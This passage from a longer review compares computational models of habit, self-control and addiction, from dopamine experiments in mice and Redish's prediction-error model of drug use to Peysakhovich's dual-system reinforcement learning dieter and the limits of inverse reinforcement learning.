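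The researchers also used light to trigger extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum while mice were at the central port. Over the session, the mice came to favor the response that the extra dopamine had accompanied. They showed no bias on the individual trials with stimulation, so the dopamine was not simply making them move to one side. They also did not seek out places where they received the stimulation, which suggests it was not rewarding.

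Silencing the tail had no significant effect early in training, but began to affect choices consistently once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time. The study's simulations suggest this is because a value-free controller can't learn the task alone. It starts by choosing at random and then reinforces those random choices. A controller that learns from reward has to find the right responses first, and the value-free controller then copies them. The two together learn faster than the reward learner alone. If the reward learner's links fade once the water is predictable, control passes to the habit without an arbitrator.

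The evidence that dopamine in the tail of the striatum reinforces repetition is strong because it includes interventions as well as recordings, though most of the recordings came from only six or seven mice per region. The same region also responds to threats, and it is unclear how the two signals are related. Since the mice were thirsty throughout, the experiment doesn't show that this signal keeps an overtrained rat pressing for food it doesn't want.

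A habit of this kind repeats what the agent used to do for reward. This would explain why so many habits serve the planner, as Shefrin observed, and why they can keep serving a purpose the planner has given up.

### What it costs to override such a habit

The self-control cost in Fudenberg and Levine's model comes from forgone pleasure, but no pleasure is forgone when the planner overrides a value-free habit. The habit's strength of 0.96 means that the rat has pressed the lever often and doesn't imply that any part of the rat would enjoy pressing it again.

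Any downside of overriding the habit must therefore be effort, delay or error. The driver has to keep their mind on the road, slow down at the fork, or accept that they will sometimes turn the wrong way. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, describe a theory by Eder and Dignath in which people act out of habit when choosing something else would not be worth the effort. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people first learn a sequence of actions and then face similar-looking trials in which that sequence is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The difference in speed and accuracy between these trials would measure the delay and error caused by overriding the habit.

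The two kinds of cost also respond differently to a change in appetite. If the diner is already full, cake gives less pleasure, so in the dual-self model refusing it takes less self-control. If the diner reaches for cake out of a habit that stores no values, being full would give the diner more reason to stop but should not make stopping any easier.

### Habits as parts of a plan

Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that habits and planning compete. An animal that fails a devaluation test might be acting from habit, or it might be planning badly because it is confused or can't recall which action produces which food. Speed is also a problem for the idea of competition, because a habitual movement may be over before planning has started. Damage to the habit system might restore planning just by allowing more time for it.

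They propose a hierarchy instead. With practice, actions join into a sequence that the planner can select as a unit. Once the sequence starts, each step triggers the next without any check on its results. A regular tea drinker decides to make tea, then puts the teabag in the pot, adds hot water and pours without deciding on each step. On this view, the driver chooses "drive home" on leaving work, and the left turn is one step in that sequence.

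Their best evidence comes from the second choice in the two-step task, which most researchers had ignored. Suppose a player chooses A, reaches the usual screen, picks the left-hand option there and wins. On the next trial the player chooses A again but lands on the other screen. Neither planning nor cached values would favor the left-hand option here, because the win happened on a different screen. Yet players tended to repeat the second action as well as the first, and they did so in under 379 milliseconds, compared with more than 437 when they did not complete the sequence. They did not repeat the second action if they had started with B, so they were not just confusing the two screens. Rats in a similar task also repeated whole sequences.

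Balleine and Dezfouli also use sequences to argue against value-free habits. In one experiment, rats learned two sequences of actions, each for a different food. Devaluing one food reduced the sequence that produced it, but not the individual actions. Whatever selected the sequences must therefore have evaluated their outcomes. This is a good objection to the idea that whole sequences are value-free, but the links between steps within a sequence could still be value-free.

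The hierarchy doesn't explain everything. Overtrained rats quickly stop pressing if the lever actually delivers the unwanted food, unless they have damage to the brain network for goal-directed control. This suggests that planning normally suppresses the habit. Melnikoff and colleagues also report that Morris and Cushman adapted the two-step task to detect both mechanisms, and found evidence of cached values as well as sequences.

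If the hierarchical account is right, planning and habit only partly pass the control test. The planner starts every sequence of actions, so habit never overrides it at the outset, but a sequence can continue past the point where the planner would have chosen differently. On this account, the driver who ends up at the old house has only one decision-maker, which failed to check its plan.

### Knowing better and doing otherwise

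Philosophers have a much older problem, which they call weakness of will. People often appear to judge one option better, be free to take it, and deliberately take another. This seems impossible if people always try to do what they judge best.

Julia Haas, in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, explains weakness of will as a disagreement among systems that value actions differently. A deliberative system plans, a habitual system uses cached values, and a hardwired system produces innate approach and withdrawal. As in the 2005 model of rats, the system likely to be most accurate takes control, even if another system assigns a higher value to a different action. If judgment comes from the deliberative system, a person can judge one action best but do another when a different system takes control.

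Haas takes her example of habitual weakness of will from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who described lying in bed and realizing that he had forgotten to brush his teeth. He judged it better to stay in bed, but got up and brushed them anyway. In *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, Haas expects such weakness to correct itself, because after a night or two the habitual system would register the bad results. That is true of cached values. But if the habit is value-free, getting up to brush would strengthen it, and the two systems would not disagree about value, because only one of them would be valuing anything.

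A second kind of weakness involves search pruning. In an example from J. L. Austin, a diner calmly helps himself to an ice-cream dessert against his better judgment. Haas suggests that the sight of the dessert sets off a hardwired response that cuts every alternative from the planner's search. She cites an experiment by Huys and colleagues in which people stopped considering sequences of actions that began with a large loss. A large temptation could plausibly have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't show this.

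Haas draws a stricter conclusion in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, arguing that people cannot resist whichever desire is strongest at that moment. Once arbitration has selected one system, the others shut down, so none can overrule it. People can still control very strong desires that aren't the strongest, and they do this best by understanding and exploiting how arbitration works. For example, someone might change their surroundings in advance, because the deliberative system usually takes control in unfamiliar settings.

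This argument assumes that arbitration gives one system full control, while the standard analysis of the two-step task uses a weighted average of the two systems' values. But averaging would not make the strict kind of self-control possible, because the player would still choose the option with the highest combined value. Fudenberg and Levine's diner doesn't exercise it either, because by the time the short-run self takes the fruit, there is no stronger desire left to resist.

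Haas's rivals all think such self-control is possible. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith give the example of Frog and Toad, who stop eating cookies because they happen to think of them as unappealing lumps of fat. The thought occurs to them without any action on their part, so no desire is needed to produce it. Alfred Mele relies on small actions that compete less directly with temptation. In his example, Ian would rather watch television than paint the shed, but telling himself to get up is easy, and he is in the habit of obeying such commands. Chandra Sripada objects that Frog and Toad are too passive, and that Mele can't explain how someone resists for several minutes while the desire remains at full strength.

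Sripada divides the mind into a deliberative system and an emotional one, and lets only the deliberative system block the other's desires. Sally's desire for key lime pie can then remain her strongest without leading her to eat any. Haas replies that Sripada gives no rule for arbitrating between the two systems, so Sally could decide both to eat the pie and not to eat it. This objection seems a little harsh, since blocking a desire is one way to arbitrate, but Sripada's theory does need to explain when blocking works.

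Another objection is that if one system blocks another, only part of Sally has resisted the pie, not Sally herself. Sripada answers that nearly every action comes from some part of a person's psychology, and that an action counts as the person's own if it reflects what they value overall. By that standard, an act of habit could also be the person's own if they still endorse the habit.

### What a controller needs to be a party to a conflict

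In the Brains Blog collection, Zina Ward warns that any theory that divides the mind is "only as solid as the partitions it relies on." A theorist can easily name two systems and then describe every failure as one defeating the other. Davidson set a demanding standard for such divisions. In a passage Haas quotes, he suggests that each of two semi-autonomous parts of the mind has its own "supporting structure of reasons" of beliefs, expectations, attitudes and desires.

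Fudenberg and Levine's short-run self comes fairly close to this, since it knows what each option gives now and ranks the options accordingly. A habit with cached values has expectations of a sort but no beliefs about what its actions lead to, and a habit that stores no values has neither the expectations nor the beliefs.

A more modest requirement is a stable aim, so that some outcomes would still be better or worse for the controller after it had learned all it could. The short-run self meets it, because it would always prefer the cake. A habit that shares the planner's reward and discount factor also has an aim, but not one that opposes the planner's. A value-free habit has no aim with fixed content, even if we say it aims at repetition. If the driver takes the new road often enough, the habit will favor it as firmly as it once favored the old one.

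It seems too strict to also require that a party act strategically, by anticipating what the other will do and planning around it. Fudenberg and Levine's original short-run self never bluffs or bargains, yet it loses something when the cake disappears. The planner in the 2005 model would also fail this requirement, since it assumes that all later choices will be the best ones. It seems better to require only a stable aim and to treat strategic ability as a separate matter that affects the course of the conflict.

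A commitment can be harder to make when the impulsive self has some foresight. Fudenberg and Levine's partly patient impulsive self, for example, resists booking a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. A habit that stores no values can't resist the booking, so the planner would only have to make the effort of arranging it.

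## Addiction: cached values that stay wrong and a planner that loses control

In the cases so far, a cached value can lag behind the planner for years, but it would eventually catch up if the world stayed the same. Addiction may be an exception. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) recalls that early definitions attributed addiction to a lack of will, and that this idea produced no reliable treatment. Two models from 2004 offer mechanisms instead. In one, the drug corrupts the signal that trains the habit, so each dose makes the cached value less accurate. In the other, cues can take control away from the planner, which accounts for this risk when choosing where to go.

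### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Learning normally stops once the cached value matches the reward and the prediction error is zero. Dopamine appears to carry this error, because an unexpected reward produces a burst of it and a fully expected one doesn't. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, and nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly, whether or not the user expected the drug. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish worked out what would happen if the brain treated this extra dopamine as a prediction error:

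δ = max{ γ^d · [r + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D }

V(s) ← V(s) + α · δ

V(s) is the cached value of being in situation s, and d is how long the agent spends there before moving on to s′. The drug gives an ordinary reward, r, which the agent can learn to predict. It also gives a dopamine surge, D, which learning cannot cancel. Because of the maximum, the error never falls below D, however high the cached value already is.

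Redish's simulated drug had r = 1 and D = 0.025. The table compares it with a food that also has r = 1 but produces no surge. The comparison uses a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting.

| Times received | Cached value of food | Next error for food | Cached value of drug | Next error for drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.025 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.025 |
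| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.16 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.16 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.41 | 0.025 |

For the first few dozen doses, the drug is hardly different from food. After that, each dose adds another 0.0025 to the drug's cached value, without limit. If the agent could have something worth 2 instead, the alternative would have the higher cached value until the 436th dose, and the drug would from then on. A planner that knew the drug was worth 1 would always favor the alternative. More experience therefore makes habit and planner disagree, whereas it brought them into agreement about the diner's cake.

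The model fits several facts about drug use. Animals and people take less cocaine when the alternative is better, which may be why giving patients vouchers for staying off drugs helps some of them. In the model, vouchers work best early, before the cached value has grown. Higher costs also reduce drug use, but less than they reduce the pursuit of natural rewards. In Redish's simulations, the drop was about half as steep. According to Redish, economists' theory of rational addiction, in which addicts knowingly maximize utility over time, predicts no such difference. He also predicted that both the cue and the drug itself would release dopamine in an experienced animal, and other researchers found this in rats trained with cocaine.

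Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that any value in the brain grows without limit. In a second version of the model, each dose makes all dopamine signals 1% less effective. With the settings in the table, the cached value of the drug would level off at about 1, but the value of food would fall to about 0.05 by the 300th dose, so the agent would still prefer the drug. In *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, Smith describes some evidence of blunted signals from a study by Anna Konova and colleagues, who found weaker prediction-error signals in people addicted to cocaine.

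### The blocking experiments

Redish's riskiest prediction was that blocking would not occur with cocaine. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light later presented with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine always produces a positive prediction error, an animal given cocaine instead of food should learn about the light as well.

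Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine may have been the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the reabsorption of dopamine and inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine strengthens their brief bursts, which seem to carry the error. The idea may still hold for nicotine, but Redish's prediction was about cocaine.

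Jaffe and colleagues began with 134 rats, giving some food and others nicotine. For ten days, half of each group had a first cue paired with the reward, while the other half had the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more days, all the rats had a second cue paired with the reward, and the rats that had the first pairing also had the original cue. The researchers then gave each rat two levers, one of which switched on the second cue. A rat that had learned nothing about this cue should press both levers equally.

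Rats trained with food showed blocking: 69% of their presses were on the second cue's lever if that cue had been the only predictor of food, but 59% if the first cue already predicted it. For nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, which shows no sign of blocking. But neither nicotine figure was reliably above 50%. If the rats learned almost nothing about the second cue even when it alone predicted nicotine, there was no learning to block. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

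The researchers put more weight on the rats that had responded most to the first cue. In the seven nicotine rats in this group, the share of presses fell from 91% for the first cue to 74% for the second, which was not a significant drop. In the eight food rats, it fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. With so few animals, the 17-point drop in the nicotine rats could easily be real, so this is weak evidence that blocking does not occur with nicotine.

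Later models allow for blocking. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a threshold for reward that rises with long use, and predicts blocking with cocaine. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) instead divides the habit into levels, from an abstract choice such as "get the drug" down to single movements. Each level learns partly from the value at the level above, and the drug adds a fixed bias each time a value passes down. Blocking still occurs because the values eventually stop changing, but they differ from level to level.

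Suppose there are five levels, the bias is 2, and the drug gives a pleasure of 10 followed by a punishment of 16. At the top level, drug-taking has the correct value of −6. Its values at the levels below settle at −4, −2, 0 and 2, so it ends up with a positive value at the lowest level despite its net harm. For food with the same pleasure and punishment, the value would settle at −6 at every level.

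As in the 2005 model of rats, the level with the most certain estimate takes control, and with practice that becomes the lowest level. A steady bias does not make an estimate less certain, so this rule cannot detect it. Early in drug use, the top level is still in control, and punishment would stop the agent before the low-level values could build up. After long use, punishment would come too late to prevent that build-up. This agrees with experiments in which rats kept seeking cocaine despite punishment only after long use.

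The model also accounts for the timing of dopamine release in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Drug cues soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which Keramati and Gutkin associate with abstract choices, but only later in the dorsolateral striatum, which they associate with habits. Damage to the ventral striatum prevented the later response on the same side of the brain. This supports the idea that learning passes from one region to the other, but it doesn't show that a bias builds up on the way.

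### A planner that expects to lose control

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the economists Bernheim and Rangel start from three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and they understand this about themselves. In their model, a cue can put a person into a hot mode, in which they take the drug regardless of what they would prefer on reflection. The blog summary *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015) says this happens because the drug disrupts the brain's predictions of near-term pleasure. Unlike in Fudenberg and Levine's model, no amount of effort can stop a person in the hot mode from taking the drug.

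At the start of each period, the person is in a cool mode and chooses an activity. They can go somewhere with many cues, stay away from cues at some loss of enjoyment, or enter rehabilitation, where they cannot use the drug. They also decide whether they intend to use. The value of being in addictive state s is

V(s) = max { u + σ · b + γ · [(1 − σ) · V(s − 1) + σ · V(s + 1)] }

Here u is the utility of the activity, b is the immediate benefit of the drug and σ is the probability of using it. This probability is 1 if the person intends to use, 0 in rehabilitation, and otherwise the chance that a cue sets off the hot mode. Using moves the person to a higher state and abstaining moves them down one.

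Suppose a party has a utility of 5, an evening at home 3 and rehabilitation 0, and the drug adds 4. Suppose also that the discounted future is worth 20 after abstaining and 10 after using. A lapse then gains 4 now and loses 10 later, a net loss of 6. Going to the party intending to use is worth 5 + 4 + 10 = 19. The table gives the other options, keeping the future values fixed for simplicity.

| Chance of hot mode at the party | Chance at home | Value of party | Value of home | Value of rehabilitation | Gain if cues had no effect |
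|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 23.8 | 22.7 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 22 | 22.4 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 70% | 19.6 | 18.8 | 20 | 5 |

If the person has low sensitivity to cues, they risk going to the party. If they are more sensitive, they stay at home, and at the highest sensitivity they give up a party worth 5 to enter rehabilitation. The planner in the 2005 model of rats does not account for later lapses, so it would choose the party every time.

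The last column compares the best available option with the 25 that the party would be worth if cues had no effect. Bernheim and Rangel prove that removing the effect of cues always brings a gain when the hot mode is possible and intending to use is not a best choice. Their model also allows for cases where using is the best choice in every state, and freedom from cues is then worth nothing. Someone whose future would be only 4 better after abstaining has no reason to resist, and heavily addicted people may reach that point and resign themselves to using.

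A higher price can reduce drug use even among people whom nothing stops in the hot mode, because it can change where they go. In the middle row, if the drug were cheaper and b were 6, a lapse would lose only 4. The person would then go to the party, which would be worth 23, compared with 22.6 for staying at home. Raising the price until b is 4 keeps the person at home, which cuts the chance of use from 50% to 10%. Evidence that addicts buy less when prices rise therefore doesn't refute the hot mode.

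### Letting small temptations through

A planner could also let some impulses pass because they are not worth stopping. Benhabib and Bisin (2002), in *Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions*, describe an automatic process that responds to temptation and a controlled process that keeps a goal in mind. Keeping the goal in mind takes attention, at a cost κ. The controlled process blocks the impulse only if

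U(x) − U(x_I) > κ

where x is the choice that serves the goal, x_I is the impulsive choice and U is the person's considered utility. If κ is 4, the person stops an impulse that would lose 6 but allows one that would lose 2. If stress at work raises κ to 7, both go through.

Benhabib and Bisin apply this to saving. When temptations are larger on average, their consumer exercises self-control more often but sets a less ambitious saving goal. A distracted consumer also sets a less ambitious goal, but exercises self-control less often.

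In this account, a person never loses more than κ to a temptation, because they exert control, which loses them only κ, whenever giving in would be worse. With κ = 4, removing an impulse that would lose them 100 is therefore worth at most 4. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, removing a 50% chance of a lapse that would lose 100 is worth 50. How much precaution is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on which model is closer to the truth.

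To distinguish the two models, a test would have to raise the stakes without warning after the cue had appeared. Benhabib and Bisin's person would then stop, while Bernheim and Rangel's person would not if already in the hot mode. Experiments in which people know the prices or rewards in advance cannot distinguish the models, because Bernheim and Rangel's person can respond by avoiding the cue.

### Stronger habits, weaker planning or faulty arbitration?

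The clinical evidence concerns compulsive disorders in general, where people keep repeating an act despite its bad results. They might have unusually strong habits, weak planning, or a faulty rule for choosing between the two.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Disorders of compulsivity*, compared 19 people with alcohol use disorder, 30 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 20 with depression against healthy people of similar age and sex. In each of about 280 trials, participants made two choices to reach a colored coin. Trials where only one color counted, and that color could change, favored planning, while trials where every color counted favored cached values. For each choice, the researchers calculated which controller would have been more likely to make it.

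| Patients | Choices that fit planning better, one color counts | Same, every color counts | Switches between controllers, every color counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use disorder | 50.6% (controls 58.3%) | 44.8% (controls 34.0%) | 52.5% (controls 47.2%) |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 52.8% (controls 61.9%) | 37.0% (controls 32.2%) | 51.5% (controls 46.1%) |
| Depression | 56.5% (controls 58.6%) | 43.1% (controls 34.1%) | 50.0% (controls 48.4%) |

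The patients with alcohol use disorder planned significantly less than their controls when planning was useful, and significantly more when it wasn't. Stronger habits would explain the first difference but not the second, so Ruan and colleagues attribute the pattern to faulty arbitration between the two controllers. The patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder also planned less when it was useful, and they switched between controllers significantly more often when cached values would have been enough. The alcohol group switched more often too, but that difference fell just short of significance.

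A simpler explanation is that the patients chose more randomly. That would roughly account for their share of planned choices being closer to 50% than the controls' share in all three groups and both kinds of trial. All three groups also earned fewer coins. The patients were taking medication, and Ruan and colleagues, who call their conclusion exploratory, could not rule out differences in working memory or intelligence. A model of pure planning also fitted the choices better than their model of arbitration did.

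Earlier studies of alcohol use, which Ruan and colleagues summarize, point somewhat more towards weak planning than towards stronger habits. One found that patients planned less than other people but relied on cached values about as much. In a three-year study of young adults, those who planned less tended to binge-drink more. But a brain-imaging study found less activity in regions linked to planning and more in regions linked to habit.

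Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a devaluation test in people. Cocaine users responded more often than controls to cues for outcomes that no longer had any value, but about equally often to cues for outcomes that did. That looks like a strong habit, but the users also did worse on a control task in which they were told to respond to the valuable cues and ignore the rest, so they may have had trouble holding back or following instructions.

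None of these tests involved the patients' own drug. At least in its original form, Redish's mechanism inflates only the drug's cached value, so a person could have this fault and still learn normally about coins. The clinical results are therefore weak evidence about whether addicts' cached values are corrupt. Different patients may also have different problems. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) came to treat addiction as a failure of the decision-making system that can begin at several points.

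### A corrupted estimate or a different aim?

The cached values in Redish's model never settle, and those in Keramati and Gutkin's settle at the wrong levels. This is awkward for the full-information test, which, taken literally, would count the lasting disagreement as a difference of aim.

It seems better to call a habit fully informed only if its prediction errors reflect the rewards the agent actually gets. By that standard, the habit in Redish's model has a corrupted estimate. Treating the dopamine surge as an extra reward of 0.025 doesn't explain the habit's value, which would then settle at 1.025. In the model it reaches 3.41 after a thousand doses and keeps rising, and no reward the agent receives adds up to that figure. Without the surge, the equation becomes the ordinary one, and about 30 more doses would bring the value back to within 0.1 of the drug's true worth. Real unlearning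 is probably slower, since Redish notes that dopamine neurons respond much less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one.

Keramati and Gutkin's case is less clear, because their lowest level behaves exactly like a habit that gives the drug a value 8 higher than the planner does. This can be called an error because the bias comes from how the levels pass on values, not from anything the lowest level enjoys. The hot mode ignores preferences, so it has no aim to compare with the planner's. Benhabib and Bisin call the automatic process's payoffs "distorted", which suggests an error, but they also call them temporary preferences, which suggests a separate aim.

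Redish's original agent has only one controller, so the control test does not apply to it. Keramati and Gutkin's levels pass the test because each can be in control when another favors something else. Bernheim and Rangel's person also passes, although the cool self can win only by preventing the hot mode from starting.

The person who gives up a party to enter rehabilitation also passes the commitment test, even though no second self wants the drug. The driver would stop wanting to close the old road once the habit had learned. A habit corrupted by the drug never learns, so a planner would have reason to keep the drug out of reach for as long as it distorted learning.

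In Bernheim and Rangel's model, the wish can also fade because of abstinence. Each period of abstinence moves the person down one state, and if their sensitivity to cues falls as well, the most they would give up to be free of cues might drop from 5 to 2.6 and then to 1.2. But abstinence never returns anyone to the state of someone who has never used the drug, the only state in which the model guarantees that cues have no effect.

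## A dieter in a grid world: the dual-self model in sequential decisions

The addict in Bernheim and Rangel's model skips a party because a cue there might override their choice. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) describes a simulated dieter that also avoids temptation, by taking a longer route around a doughnut to reach a kale smoothie. It takes the detour because the doughnut is harder to resist at close range, although no cue can override its choice.

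The paper applies Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model to Markov decision problems, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. Peysakhovich calls the two selves system 1 and system 2, after psychologists' names for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. His system 1 can look ahead in any such problem, and it can differ from system 2 both in what it finds rewarding and in how it discounts future rewards.

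### Doughnut or kale

System 1 gives the doughnut a reward of 1 and the kale 0. System 2 is on a diet and gives them −1 and 1. The agent takes the action a that maximizes

r₂(a) − ψ · [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards and a* is the action system 1 ranks highest. The second term is the self-control cost, with ψ in the place of Fudenberg and Levine's k. Eating the doughnut requires no control and is worth −1. Kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the agent chooses it if ψ is at most 2.

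Now suppose the agent chooses a snack today and eats it n periods later. System 2 discounts both rewards by γ₂ⁿ and system 1 discounts them by γ₁ⁿ, so the agent chooses kale if ψ is at most 2 · (γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ. The table uses the values from Peysakhovich's simulation, γ₂ = 0.99, γ₁ = 0.6 and ψ = 5.

| Periods until the snack | System 2's gain from kale | Cost of overruling system 1 | Highest ψ at which the agent chooses kale | Choice at ψ = 5 |
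|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2 | doughnut |
| 1 | 1.98 | 3.00 | 3.3 | doughnut |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.80 | 5.4 | kale |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1.08 | 9.0 | kale |

The agent's choice flips between one and two periods ahead, although both snacks always arrive at the same time. The two systems' different discount factors cause the flip, not their different rewards. If the discount factors were the same, the systems would still disagree about doughnuts, but the limit on ψ would be 2 at any distance, so the agent's choice would not depend on how far away the snacks were.

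Choosing kale in advance is a commitment if it removes the doughnut at snack time. The agent would give up as much as 0.16 for this commitment with two periods' notice, and 0.86 with three. With one period's notice, it would refuse the commitment even if it had to give up nothing. The agent passes the commitment test only if someone offers it the choice early enough, as does Fudenberg and Levine's diner with the partly patient impulsive self.

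Peysakhovich also considers whether an agent who will be offered a doughnut at lunch tomorrow would pay today to have kale there too. If ψ is above 2, the agent would pay nothing, because it would eat the doughnut anyway. If ψ is lower, the effort of choosing kale tomorrow reduces what the agent is willing to pay. The conflict also begins today, a day before the lunch, because System 1 has a reason to oppose a purchase that would lead the agent to eat kale instead of the doughnut.

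### Why the agent walks round the doughnut

In the simulation, the agent moves one cell at a time across a grid until it reaches one of the snacks. Alone, system 1 would go straight to the doughnut, and system 2 would take the shortest path to the kale. The agent's actual path is a compromise that depends on what system 1 expects to happen after the next step.

A *naive* system 1 expects to get its way from the next step onwards. At each step, the agent's reward net of effort is

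r₂(s, a) − ψ · [Q₁(s, a*) − Q₁(s, a)]

where Q₁ is the long-run value to system 1 if all later steps follow system 1's favorite policy. Once the program has calculated Q₁, this is an ordinary reward, and standard algorithms can find the best path.

A *sophisticated* system 1 takes into account what the agent will really do. For a policy π, the agent's objective in state s is then

V₂(s, π) − ψ · [V₁(s, π₁*) − V₁(s, π)]

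where V₁ and V₂ are the long-run values to the two systems and π₁* is system 1's favorite policy. Nothing the agent does from s can change V₁(s, π₁*), so the agent in effect maximizes V₂ + ψV₁. The two values have different discount factors, so no single recursive equation covers both. Peysakhovich's algorithm keeps track of them separately and picks, in each state, the action with the highest combined value given the agent's later choices.

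He explains the difference with a game in which the agent can Stop or Go, twice. Stopping ends the game with nothing, and going twice leads to the doughnut. If ψ is 0.5, the agent will stop at the second choice, because an effort of 0.5 there saves system 2 a loss of 1. A naive system 1 still expects the doughnut, so stopping at the first choice also takes effort, but only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The agent therefore stops at the first choice to avoid the larger effort later. A sophisticated system 1 already expects no doughnut, so it loses nothing more if the agent stops early, and the agent has no reason to do so.

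With a naive system 1, the agent loses utility whenever it resists temptation by stepping away from the doughnut. With Peysakhovich's settings, each such step loses 3.2 × 0.6ⁿ, where n is the number of periods needed to reach the doughnut. Taking four steps away loses about 2.5 if the agent starts where n is 2, but only 0.9 if it starts where n is 4. A detour of four extra steps lowers the value of the kale by just 0.04, so the agent stays well away from the doughnut. With a sophisticated system 1, the agent only has to avoid the cells where it would give in, and it passes the doughnut with a margin of exactly one step.

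Peysakhovich's naive agent differs from the one in work on changing discount rates, which does not foresee its own change of mind and so takes no precautions. His naive agent takes more precautions than his sophisticated one, because only system 1 is naive and system 2 plans around it. He finds the naive version more plausible as psychology but calls the question open. His results all come from simulations, but an experiment with people could decide between the two versions, since they keep different distances from temptation.

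### What an observer would conclude

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behavior. The usual methods assume a single rational agent, and Peysakhovich tested what happens when that assumption is false. For each version of the dieter, he simulated 50 slightly random paths starting from points across the grid, and he gave the methods the true discount factors.

The rational-agent method concluded that both dieters liked doughnuts. A dieter that starts close to the doughnut eats it, and a single agent would do that only if the doughnut had a positive reward. Most of the behavior fits this mistaken conclusion quite well. An agent that discounted at 0.99 and valued kale at 1 and the doughnut at 0.93 would eat the doughnut whenever the kale was at least eight steps further away, and otherwise walk to the kale. But such an agent would never make the detour, so the detour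 is evidence against the conclusion. An assistant that missed this might offer a doughnut to a dieter who would otherwise have no snack, which lowers system 2's reward from 0 to −1.

Methods that assumed two systems and the right version of system 1 inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts. With the wrong version, the sophisticated method still ranked the snacks correctly for each system when applied to the naive dieter, but the naive method gave wrong results for the sophisticated dieter.

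The task was easier because the two systems had different discount factors, the methods were given those factors, and they had to estimate only four numbers, one for each snack and system. If both discount factors were 0.99, the sophisticated dieter would choose exactly like one rational agent with a reward of r₂ + ψr₁ (4 for the doughnut and 1 for the kale), so no amount of behavior on the grid would reveal a second system.

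The problem gets much harder with more freedom. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied single agents that do not discount at a constant rate. In their example, a reward t periods away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). Joining a gym costs 1, exercising a period later costs 16, and the benefit of 30 comes a period after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent would go home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins, so an observer would see no sign that it valued exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment, several reward functions fit the behavior of such an agent, even with unlimited observation, and that these can imply different optimal behavior for an agent with constant discounting.

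Mistaken beliefs add to the ambiguity, because someone who walks past the kale might think the shop has run out. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows for both false beliefs and changing discount rates, and finds that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

System 1 may also have no preferences. In *Dual decision processes*, one self repeats what the person did in similar situations. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), system 1 picks what is easy or familiar, and system 2 overrides it when the choice is not good enough. If the dieter ate doughnuts for either of these reasons, Peysakhovich's two-system method would probably still assign system 1 a reward for eating them, because the method assumes two sets of rewards rather than testing for them.

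Website designers face the same problem with real users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these designers to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, while the guest hopes that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, system 2 decides whether to visit a website, but after each item there is some chance that system 1 makes the user continue to the next.

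Suppose a user is interested in five items on average. Each is worth 2 until the interest runs out, and every item takes time worth 1. If system 1 then has a 50% chance of carrying the user on after each item, the average visit lasts 6 items and is worth a net 4 to system 2. At 80%, it lasts 9 items and is worth 1. At 90%, it would last 14 items and be worth −4, so the user stops visiting. A designer who measured success by the length of visits would see steady improvement until that happened.

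### Where the conflict comes from

Peysakhovich's two systems pass the full-information test because he gives them different fixed rewards. Both plan with a correct model of the grid, so neither is a habit. He acknowledges this limit and suggests that model-free learning might explain why the rewards differ. System 1 could learn from a few doughnuts that they are delicious, but miss the harm to the diet because it comes so much later.

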